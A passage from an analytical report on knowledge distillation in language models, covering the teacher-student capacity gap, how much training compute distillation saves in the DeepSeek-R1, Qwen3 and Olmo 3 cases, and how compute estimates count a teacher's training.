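The law also implies that a teacher can be too good for its student, an effect that researchers call the capacity gap. In the example, a teacher with a loss of 2.25 produces a student with a loss of 2.42. A better teacher, at 1.8, lowers the student's loss to 2.35, but a teacher at 1.5 raises it back to 2.42. As the teacher improves, the first term of the formula falls and the copying penalty rises, and past some point the penalty rises faster than the first term falls. The result for the teacher at 1.5 is an extrapolation, because the strongest models in the study had losses of about 1.9, but the researchers did see the reversal in their own runs. Better teachers were also harder to copy in every case, as measured by the KL divergence between teacher and student.

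They offer an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the right answer to a task combines two patterns, with strengths 4 and 3. A model can give each pattern a weight, but the square root of the sum of the squared weights can't exceed 4. The student can represent only the first pattern.

- A limited teacher also knows only the first pattern. It gives it the full weight of 4, and the student copies that exactly.
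- A better teacher knows both. The ideal weights of 4 and 3 would use up 5 units, so it scales them down to 3.2 and 2.4. Its total error falls from 3 to 1. But the student can copy only the 3.2, so it now gets the first pattern wrong as well as missing the second, and its error rises from 3 to 3.1.

The better teacher has used part of its capacity on something the student can't learn, leaving less for something the student can. The researchers prove this for the simplified model and present it as an intuition for real language models, which are far more complicated.

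*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) reports a roughly linear rule in which the student's size alone determines the best size of teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case that holds when every teacher has trained on the amount of text that suits its size. In a small experiment with artificial puzzles, they kept the teacher's size fixed and gave it more training data, and past a certain point its students got worse. The capacity gap is therefore a gap between what the two models have learned, and size is only one cause of it. More training for the student can close part of it, as Song and Zheng point out, so the best teacher for a short training run may not be the best for a long one.

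The gap also limits how far a small student can benefit from further progress at the frontier.

### Who pays for the teacher

In the example, a developer that distills from another developer's teacher saves 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP compared with ordinary training. The teacher's owner had already used 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train it, 30 times the saving. If that teacher had no other purpose, the two developers together used over five times the compute that ordinary training would have taken, and the teacher's owner used most of it.

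Distillation can still reduce total compute, even counting the teacher's training, when one teacher is used for many students. Suppose the teacher in the example is used to train a series of students of the same size, each of which would otherwise have needed 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP of ordinary training. If the teacher scores the text again for every student, the total falls below that of ordinary training after about 30 students. If the developer stores the scores and trains every student on the same text, the total falls below it after nine, and with a hundred students it is about half of what ordinary training would have used.

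If a teacher already serves paying users, its owner would have trained it anyway, so distillation reduces total compute by the 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that the student's developer saves.

The claim that distillation shifts compute more than it reduces it therefore holds when a teacher is built for one student, but it weakens with each further use of the teacher. In all these cases, someone must have trained the teacher first. The first developer to reach a given level of capability therefore can't get the saving, and later developers can get it only if they have access to a suitable teacher's outputs.

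Break-even after nine students also assumes that storing the teacher's scores is practical. With the study's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the full scores for the example's 10.9 billion tokens would fill 1.4 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position made the students worse, but Busbridge and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost quality by giving the actual next token 30% of the weight in training. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found that 15 stored probabilities per token were enough when students trained on reasoning traces. The teacher no longer had to run during training, which cut the time for each training step by 38%. Storing fewer probabilities therefore makes sharing a teacher more practical, at least inside a company that can read its own model's probabilities.

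### Where the law may not apply

The largest model in the study had 12.6 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's leading models, and frontier developers use far more compute than its experiments did. The law describes how well a model predicts web text. Scores on common English tests followed this measure closely, but most of the models did little better than guessing on GsM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad exam. The study therefore can't show how much compute distillation saves when the goal is a skill like mathematics. Some of the longer runs also repeated text, which Busbridge and colleagues list as one possible reason they did not find the benefit from very long distillation that earlier work had found for image classifiers.

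The distillation method also limits the results, because every student trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which most outside developers can't get from a paid interface. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on a teacher's text, but say this still needs testing. Song and Zheng likewise limit the law to pre-training on existing text.

Research on reasoning models gives some reason for doubt, especially about whether a single number can describe a teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers and students and fine-tuned each student on the teacher's reasoning traces. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. The capacity gap could explain this, as well as the poor results when DeepSeek-R1 taught a 3-billion-parameter student.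 But teachers from unrelated model families often gave worse results too, and neither a teacher's size nor its own reasoning scores reliably predicted how much its students would improve. The Apple experiments could not have shown such differences, because all their models shared one design and learned from one kind of text.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found something closer to the capacity gap. Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers. They did better when trained on a mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers. Short traces and smaller teachers also use less compute.

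*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to repeating the Apple comparison for reasoning, because it also holds compute equal. One teacher answered the same prompts twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without. The traces made its outputs 5 to 20 times longer, so a developer that trains on them could instead have trained a larger student on the short answers with the same compute. Reasoning traces were the better use of compute only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, a curriculum with 25–50% reasoning data gave most of the gain in accuracy for much less compute. Both options are distillation, so the experiment doesn't show how either compares with training without a teacher.

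Weak teachers pose the most direct challenge to the law's conclusions about when distillation saves compute. Later work on pre-training has also produced students that beat their teachers. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports one pairing in which the teacher scored 38.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and its student scored 48.8%. Ordinary training might have done as well without the teacher, so this comparison doesn't show that distillation was better.

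On-policy distillation may make a bigger difference. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models with reinforcement learning and then used them to teach larger ones from the same family. Each larger model's best score was higher than its teacher's. Early in training, the student's accuracy on new problems rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting point.

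If a small specialist can teach a much larger model, a developer could do the reinforcement learning on the small model, where each attempt takes less compute, and transfer the result to the large one. Training a new teacher for a single student might then save compute. For pre-training, the Apple law predicts that this doesn't beat ordinary training, though the two may tie at the largest budgets. That prediction doesn't carry over to this case, because it depends on the assumption that teacher and student could learn the same thing from the same text. It remains to be shown whether the whole procedure takes less compute than reinforcement learning on the large model. That would require a comparison at equal compute, like the one Busbridge and colleagues made for pre-training.

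## How much compute distillation has saved in practice

The Apple experiments measured how well models predict web text. Evidence on skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions comes mostly from developers' reports on their own models, and these reports seldom compare models trained with equal compute. They show very large savings on some tests and none on others, so any estimate depends heavily on which tests are used.

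### Imitation before reasoning traces

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on standard tests the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the training text. The students learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

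Developers who later trained students on reasoning traces got very different results.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes six student models and how DeepSeek made their training data. DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from a partly trained version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and threw out those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. That produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and code. Another 200,000 or so examples, on subjects such as writing and translation, came partly from the data for DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. The full set has 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek fine-tuned each student on it for two to three passes, with no reinforcement learning.

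A footnote in Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes these students as having learned from R1's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. Matching probabilities would also have been awkward because the students are Qwen and Llama models, whose tokenizers differ from R1's. The distinction matters because most outside developers can get only text from a teacher.

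The table gives DeepSeek's results in percent. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
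| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, on both mathematics tests, but it did much worse on science and code. Going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters added 10 points on the mathematics test MATH-500 but 28 on the science test GPQA.

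DeepSeek then tested whether a model of this size could learn to reason without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of the 32-billion-parameter student, with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. The next table also includes the version that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, released after ordinary post-training without long reasoning traces. That version's scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), so small differences from the other rows may be due to different test settings.

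| Post-training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ordinary post-training | 18.8 | 84.6 | 49.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's text | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Distillation gave better results on every test and probably used less compute. By the 6ND rule, the fine-tuning took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The compute for the reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. DeepSeek used 512 answers per step to train R1-Zero, a larger model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. If this run did the same, and its answers were as long on average as those in the distillation set, the model would have written 27 billion tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, the run would have taken about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, several times as much as the fine-tuning. Generating the text for distillation added little compute,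 since DeepSeek reports only 5,000 GPU hours for creating its fine-tuning data. These estimates exclude the compute used to train R1 itself.

### Qwen3's small models

Alibaba reports a more direct measurement for Qwen3, its next generation of models. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning. For six smaller models, Alibaba instead used distillation from two of the large ones, first training the smaller models on text from the large ones and then using on-policy distillation.

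To measure the benefit of the second step, Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first step and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and code problems. The figures in brackets show how often at least one of 64 attempts was correct.

| | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |
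| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (90.0) | 67.6 (90.0) | 74.4 (93.3) |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.5 (83.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |

On-policy distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning did and gave higher scores, so the saving at equal scores would be more than tenfold. The figures in brackets suggest that distillation helped the student solve problems it couldn't solve before, while reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

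The saving probably comes from the student needing far fewer answers than in reinforcement learning, not from each training step using less compute. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), scoring the student's answers with three frozen models instead of one made each step only 20% longer (1,043 seconds instead of 868), because most of the time went on writing the answers. Reinforcement learning also requires the student to write answers, so distillation's steps are unlikely to use much less compute. The student would need fewer answers with a teacher because the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives one verdict on a whole answer.

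The tenfold figure has three limitations. Both runs began from a student that had already trained on a teacher's text, the figure leaves out the teacher's four stages of post-training, and post-training is a small part of total training compute. Pre-training an 8-billion-parameter model on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours, which is only 2.6 × 10²² FLOP even if Alibaba used chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 40% utilisation. Cutting that to a tenth lowers the student's own training compute by just over 1%.

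Distillation could save much more compute if it lets a developer do less pre-training. Measuring this saving requires estimating how much more pre-training a model without a teacher would need to reach the same scores.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined how much compute distillation had saved, as part of asking whether a developer could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. It first looked at the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It judged that they needed several times less pre-training compute than usual for their GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores.

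The wide gap between the two tests made Epoch AI suspicious of both figures. It therefore separated savings on particular tests from savings for a student that keeps about 95% of its teacher's performance across many domains. This report calls the first a narrow saving and the second a broad saving. For the broad saving, Epoch AI relied on two cases, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models, which it concluded "weakly suggest" a several-fold gain. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

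The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data and code for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, say that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3-32B. The two models are the same size, so Olmo 3 also used about a sixth of the pre-training compute. Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap with the best open models at this scale, though Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming them. In the paper's results, even the later Olmo 3.1 version beats Qwen3-32B on just 7 of 16 tests. It is much better at following instructions but scores 57.5% on GPQA, compared with 67.3% for Qwen3-32B.

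Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, since the Olmo team also improved its data and training methods. That limit holds only if the rest of the Olmo recipe was at least as efficient as Alibaba's. Olmo 3's recipe also drew on the OpenThoughts reasoning data, whose traces came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Alibaba used answers from the same model to start Qwen3-32B's reasoning training, so the comparison is not between a distilled model and an undistilled one. Better data could explain much of the difference, and so could diminishing returns, since a model of this size may gain little from its last several trillion training tokens. Olmo 3 is therefore poor evidence for any particular saving from distillation.

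Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's mini models that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But Epoch AI calls this an optimistic way to frame the comparison, and scores for earlier models support that view.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
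| MATH-500 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 96.4 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.0 | 40.2 | 75.7 | 60.0 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 78.8 | 66.0 | – | – |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | – | 47.0 | 7.0 |

The GPT-4o figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and the o1 figures from *DeepSeek-R1*. The mini models nearly match the full ones in mathematics and fall furthest behind on factual knowledge, where o1-mini answered 7% of questions correctly and o1 answered 47%. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the mini models, so it's uncertain how much of their quality comes from distillation. Small models often train on extra text, so having fewer parameters doesn't guarantee less training compute.

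### Why the savings in mathematics look so large

The estimate for MATH includes more than the teacher's contribution, because R1's students write long reasoning traces and most of the older models one might compare them with do not. The three versions of Qwen2.5-32B help to separate the teacher's effect from that of long reasoning. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning without a teacher gave 7.0 of the 9.7 points that distillation added to Alibaba's ordinary version. It gave about half of the gain on AIME 2024 and a little under half on GPQA. A comparison with models that don't reason at length therefore attributes to the teacher gains that a student could have made alone, though with more post-training compute.

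Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711. A student that reasons like R1 will use much more compute per question than a non-reasoning model of the same size, and estimates based on training compute don't include this extra compute.

The results also depend on the student's starting model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen students started from Qwen2.5-Math, which was already specialised in mathematics before distillation from R1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student started from a general model. It scored about 5 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME and 4 points lower on MATH-500, but almost the same on GPQA and slightly higher on LiveCodeBench. The specialised starting model may therefore explain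 part of the Qwen student's advantage in mathematics, but a strong general model was enough to get most of the benefit of distillation.

MATH-500 is also too easy for these models to give a good estimate of the compute saved. The students with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters all scored between 93.9% and 94.5%. Because even a fivefold increase in model size barely changes the score, a small error in the score leads to a large error in the compute estimated from it.

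### Broad ability

R1's students perform very differently on tests outside mathematics and code. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter student with its teacher, with Alibaba's ordinary version of the same base model, and with Qwen3-14B, a student with less than half as many parameters. All scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

| Test | R1 | R1's 32B student | Ordinary Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
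|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 18.8 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (broad exam) | 92.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 88.6 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 71.6 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 71.3 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 92.3 | 60.8 | 74.5 | 91.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.3 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 85.4 |
| Multi-IF (the same, over several turns and languages) | 67.7 | 31.3 | 63.2 | 74.8 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 56.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 | 70.4 |

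On five of the seven tests, R1's student did worse than the ordinary version of the same base model. Distillation saved no compute for those abilities, because learning from R1 produced a weaker model than Alibaba's usual post-training did. Alibaba competes with DeepSeek, but Ettinger and colleagues found the same pattern. The student scored 26.2% on AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended requests, against 81.9% for ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. On PopQA, which asks for facts, it scored 26.7% against 28.0%, so it picked up few, if any, of the facts R1 had learned in pre-training.

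This reverses part of the 2023 result. ChatGPT's imitators impressed human raters but did poorly on tests of ability. R1's students did very well on difficult problems but poorly on open-ended requests where style counts. What a student copies seems to depend on the text its developer chooses. Three-quarters of R1's text was reasoning problems with answers that DeepSeek had checked, and its traces showed steps that a student could reuse on new problems. A student can't work out an obscure fact by reusing those steps, so its knowledge still depends mainly on its own pre-training.

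Distillation may work for more than narrow skills, despite the results from R1's students. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-14B from teachers on a wider range of tasks, and it did well on all seven tests. But Qwen3-14B also started from a newer base model than R1's students did, so the wider range of tasks may not explain all of the difference in the table.

A fairer comparison is with Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same generation and went through all four stages of post-training. The distilled Qwen3-14B scored at least 93% as high as Qwen3-32B on 22 of Alibaba's 23 tests, and 89% as high on the other, a competitive programming rating. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, Qwen3-14B needed about 2.3 times less pre-training compute.

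That comes close to Epoch AI's condition for a broad saving, but it still overstates what the teacher contributed. Before post-training, the 14-billion-parameter base model already had 96% of the larger base model's score on MMLU-Redux, though only 81% on GPQA. An undistilled model between the two sizes could probably have matched Qwen3-14B on most tests, in which case distillation saved less than a factor of 2.3 in compute on those tests. The possible saving is larger for the 8-billion-parameter student, about fourfold, but its scores fell to as little as 87% of Qwen3-32B's.

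The same reasoning applies to the mini models, since a model with several times fewer parameters would often be only somewhat worse even without a teacher. A several-fold broad saving is possible, but these comparisons fit a twofold saving about as well. The comparisons also cover only distillation in post-training, and Alibaba's students had already gone through full, compute-intensive pre-training. A developer that used a teacher throughout pre-training might save more or less than this.

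### Whether distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows

In August 2026 Lambert argued that distillation from outside models is becoming less important. He was replying to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had claimed that Chinese developers use it during reinforcement learning and increasingly depend on it. In Lambert's account, developers use a stronger model's text after pre-training, mainly to give the new model its first examples of how to reason. This helps most in a subject that is new to the developer, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American companies are far ahead. The developer must then generate and filter much more data and carry out extensive reinforcement learning. As developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, the first examples account for less of the final result.

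Lambert says that using the strongest models during reinforcement learning is expensive, and that two leading Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, came out too soon for Anthropic's Fable 5 to have influenced them much.

Olmo 3's training figures support Lambert on the share of compute. One run of supervised fine-tuning on its reasoning data took 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU hours. The extra reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 took 224 chips for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU hours, which is about twelve times as much. Olmo 3.1 scored 70% or more on tests where a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored much lower. On AIME 2025, for example, Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1% and the distilled model scored 56.3%. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models. Epoch AI agrees with Lambert that developers still need to do reinforcement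 learning themselves if they want models that reason well across many settings.

But a small share of the compute can account for a large share of the result. When Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model, it deliberately kept the first set of reasoning examples small. The model already scored 70.1% on AIME 2024 when reinforcement learning began, and it scored 85.1% after 170 steps. The starting score reflects both pre-training and the first examples, and how much each contributed is unknown. Still, reinforcement learning contributed less to the final score than its share of the compute might suggest.

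DeepSeek's training suggests that good starting examples can also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had no such examples, and its training took 101,000 GPU hours. R1 began from the same base model with a few thousand examples, which DeepSeek made by cleaning up R1-Zero's traces. It reached better scores on most tests in 41,000 GPU hours. The two runs differed in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole saving. But a developer that could get such examples from someone else's model wouldn't need the first run.

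For small models the first examples may matter even more. DeepSeek found that its own models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME through reinforcement learning alone, because their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. (A 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics did reach 22.3% through reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for a version with ordinary post-training, but R1's 7-billion-parameter student reached 55.5%.)

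More reinforcement learning at the frontier could also give later developers more to copy. R1's students were trained on traces from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so they got some of the benefit without repeating that training. Lambert's argument shows that a developer who wants the best possible model must do a growing amount of work after distillation, but it doesn't show that giving up distillation would set the developer back any less. To test that, someone would have to train the same model with and without a teacher's first examples, and measure how much extra reinforcement learning the version without them needed to catch up.

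Current practice doesn't suggest that developers are giving up distillation. In October 2026, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* described a fine-tuning set of about 430,000 worked examples for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. GLM-5.2 wrote most of the examples. Merging specialist models also makes distillation more important as a technique, but this doesn't contradict Lambert, because the teachers are the developer's own models.

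### Whether the strongest model is the best teacher

Lambert's other claim, that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, has good experimental support. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared teachers under the same sampling settings. R1 was the stronger model, scoring 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA and 23 higher on JEEBench, a set of hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet QwQ-32B's students scored 1.9 points higher on code and 2.6 higher on mathematics than R1's.

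*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) repeated the test with newer models and agent tasks. Each teacher attempted the same tasks, and the researchers trained a separate student on each teacher's attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model on the benchmarks but the worst teacher. The student of GLM 4.7, an older and weaker model, scored only 8.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a command line, and GPT-5.3-Codex's student scored about 5 points lower.

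Hidden reasoning could explain part of this result, since outside researchers can't collect a closed model's full reasoning traces. But it can't explain all of it, because Kimi K2.5, an open model that outperforms GLM 4.7 on Terminal-Bench, was also a worse teacher. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to learn from because researchers can modify and experiment with them.

He also thinks a teacher's text is very hard to use without its reasoning tokens. That may be less true for agents. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), the training examples consist of the analysis, plan and commands a teacher writes at each turn, and the computer's response. One of the four teachers was Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model. Much of what a student needs for such tasks is in the visible steps, which a provider can't hide from customers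 who pay for the work.

These experiments compare teachers on small students and fixed recipes, and they don't show that a weak teacher is enough for every purpose. Alibaba got excellent results by using its two large Qwen3 models to teach the small ones. A weaker teacher also couldn't supply correct solutions in a field where only the strongest models can produce them, and that is where Lambert expects distillation to help most. But for established skills such as school-competition mathematics and routine coding, a developer can get much of the saving from an open model well behind the frontier.

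## What compute estimates of distilled models leave out

The savings described so far are in the student's own training compute, which is usually the only figure included in public estimates. Adding the teacher's training compute makes the total about 24 times larger for one of Meta's Llama 4 models and roughly doubles it for a student of DeepSeek-R1.

### Epoch AI's counting rule

In a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI says it adds up a model's pre-training and post-training compute with equal weight. It leaves out other uses, such as generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. The essay lists three uses of compute behind a distilled model, but Epoch AI's sum covers only the student's training.

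Epoch AI's guide to its estimates, as it stood in May 2026, counts a base model's pre-training in full towards any model built on it, but doesn't mention teachers or distillation. The compute estimate for a student therefore includes all the training of a model whose parameters the student started from, but none of the training of a teacher that supplied only outputs.

If the estimate for every descendant included its base model's full training compute, the same compute would be counted many times, so Epoch AI limits how many descendants it lists. Its list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has one entry for Llama 3.1 405B and none for the variants built on it. The database's inclusion rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, also favour the version of a model family that used the most compute, so a small distilled model may have no entry even when its teacher does.

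### Llama 4 Maverick and its teacher

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. The announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives Maverick 17 billion active parameters and Behemoth 288 billion. Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens according to Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page. With 30 trillion tokens for Behemoth, the 6ND rule gives

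Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Behemoth: 6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI has the same figure for Behemoth and calls it preliminary. Its list includes Behemoth but not Maverick.

The compute estimate for Maverick roughly agrees with Meta's chip records. Meta reports 2.38 million H100 GPU hours, so the estimate would require each chip to have averaged about 260 trillion FLOP per second. Meta also says that each chip reached 390 trillion while training Behemoth. At that speed, Maverick's hours would give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.5 times the estimate.

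Behemoth's token count is less certain. In a passage about Behemoth's training, Meta says its overall data mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens, but doesn't say how many of them Behemoth was trained on. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documents, warns against confusing this number with the counts for single models. Those counts vary a lot, and Scout, the other model Meta released, was trained on about 40 trillion tokens.

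Meta used co-distillation, in which teacher and student train together. Meta says that this spread the compute for the teacher's forward passes over most of the student's data. Behemoth ran those passes for its own training, so its 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP already includes them, as 2N of the 6N for each token. If Behemoth had instead been a finished model that scored all 22 trillion tokens for Maverick, the scoring would have taken 2 × (288 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²), or 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times the compute of Maverick's own training. Adding that figure to Behemoth's training compute would count most of the passes twice.

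Meta ran extra passes of Behemoth for the new data it added to Maverick's training. Meta doesn't say how much new data it added, but it must have been less than half of the total, so the passes covered at most 11 trillion tokens and took at most 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute behind Maverick, including all of Behemoth's training, is then between 5.4 × 10²⁵ and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That range is too high in one respect, because it includes Behemoth's training after Maverick's had ended, which can't have helped Maverick. Meta hasn't said how far along Behemoth was at that point.

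### DeepSeek-R1 and its Qwen student

The 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 was a finished base model before R1 taught it anything. Its account has four entries.

| Entry | Basis of the estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of Qwen2.5-32B | Epoch AI's 7.9 × 10²⁴ for the 72-billion-parameter version, reduced in proportion to size | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on R1's text | 4.3 billion tokens, two to three passes | 2 × 10²¹ |
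| Writing that text | R1's 37 billion active parameters, 4.3 billion tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| R1's own training | Epoch AI's estimate | 4 × 10²⁴ |

The first entry assumes that Alibaba trained both sizes on the same amount of text. The third is too low because it counts only the text that DeepSeek kept. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU hours to create the data. Even if the chips had run at an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the whole time, that would be 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the compute used to pre-train the student.

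Epoch AI's figure for R1 roughly matches the sum of its parts. *How to Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about 15 trillion tokens of pre-training for a later version of R1, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A similar amount for R1 would bring the total to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the lower estimate for R1's post-training, about 5% of the total, would give 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

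Counting only the fine-tuning would put this student's training compute at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its full training took over 1,700 times that, and adding R1's training brings the total to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including R1 only doubles the total because R1 has about as many active parameters as the student and trained on a similar amount of text, whereas Behemoth had 17 times as many active parameters as its student, Maverick.

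### When writing the training text takes real compute

R1 wrote very little text compared with the trillions of tokens its student had already read. If a teacher writes W tokens and the student trains on D_S tokens in total, the writing takes this fraction of the student's training compute:

(N_T × W) / (3 × N_S × D_S)

The compute used to generate R1's text for its student was about 0.01% of the student's training compute. For a teacher ten times the student's size, that share would reach 25% if the teacher generated only 7.5 tokens for every 100 the student trained on.

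Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 seems to have taken around 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, produced the text. Epoch AI considers this a fairly extreme case because phi-4 is known for how much of its training text was synthetic.

Epoch AI's rule leaves that quarter out, but the omission is smaller than the error range of even the most confident estimates in its database, which is a factor of 3. Leaving out Behemoth's training, however, changes Maverick's total by more than the factor of 10 that Epoch AI allows for estimates it calls likely. OpenAI built GPT-4o for its own customers, so it would make little sense to count all of its training compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, toward phi-4.

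### What share of the teacher to count

There are four obvious rules for charging a teacher's compute to its student, and they give these totals for the two worked cases.

| What counts from the teacher | Maverick | R1's 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Forward passes only | 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| All of its training | 5.4 × 10²⁵ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
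| An equal share for each student | 2.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

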